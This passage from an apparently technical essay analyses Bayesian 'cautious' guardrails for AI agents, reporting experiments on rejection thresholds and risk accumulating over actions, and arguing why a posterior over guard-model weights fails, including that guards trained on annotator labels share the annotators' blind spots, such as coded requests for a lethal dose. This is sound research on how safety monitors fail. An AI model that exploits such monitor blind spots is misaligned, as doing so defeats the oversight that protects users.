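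When α was near zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail rejects nearly everything. The experiment therefore gives no clear practical reason to prefer the cautious guardrail to the one based on the average, even with an exact posterior.

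It also shows how risk accumulates over an agent's actions. A guardrail using the true probabilities still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. At 0.1% per action, the chance is 2.5% over 25 actions but 63% over 1,000. An agent's operator therefore has to set the risk limit for the whole task.

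### Weights and theories of the world

A Gibbs distribution over weights at T = 1 doesn't meet the main premises for such a guardrail, although it looks like a natural way to build one because it is a posterior.

Weights are continuous, so the prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero, and no positive α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues note that their proof for independent data also fails for uncountable sets of theories. Rounding the weights makes the set finite but doesn't help much. A rank-8 LoRA correction of one matrix can have 65,536 weights, and at 16 bits each, a uniform prior gives each setting a probability of 2^−1,048,576. Counting all settings that make the same predictions as one theory raises this probability by an unknown amount.

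The network may also be unable to represent the true relation between messages and harm. Bengio and colleagues say that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Even the most pessimistic of these theories can understate the danger.

Sampling is also difficult because the cautious rule depends on theories with very low posterior probability. A sampler would need about 60,000 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including a theory with a probability of 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching directly for a cautious theory, for instance by sampling at low temperature. With a Gibbs distribution, this would mean adding −ln P(harm | query, w) to U and lowering the temperature, separately for each query. But changing a large network's answer to one unusual message probably requires almost no increase in training loss. The search would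 then find a plausible network that predicts harm for nearly any such message, and the guard would escalate far too often.

The most basic mismatch is that a guard model's weights determine the probability that an annotator labels a message unsafe, while a theory in the sense of Bengio and colleagues gives the probability that someone gets hurt. They discuss a similar gap between harm that occurs and harm that a system records. As long as the records are correct, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour the theory of actual harm. If annotators regularly miss a coded way of asking for a lethal dose, even exact samples from the posterior will miss it, and their predictions will agree.
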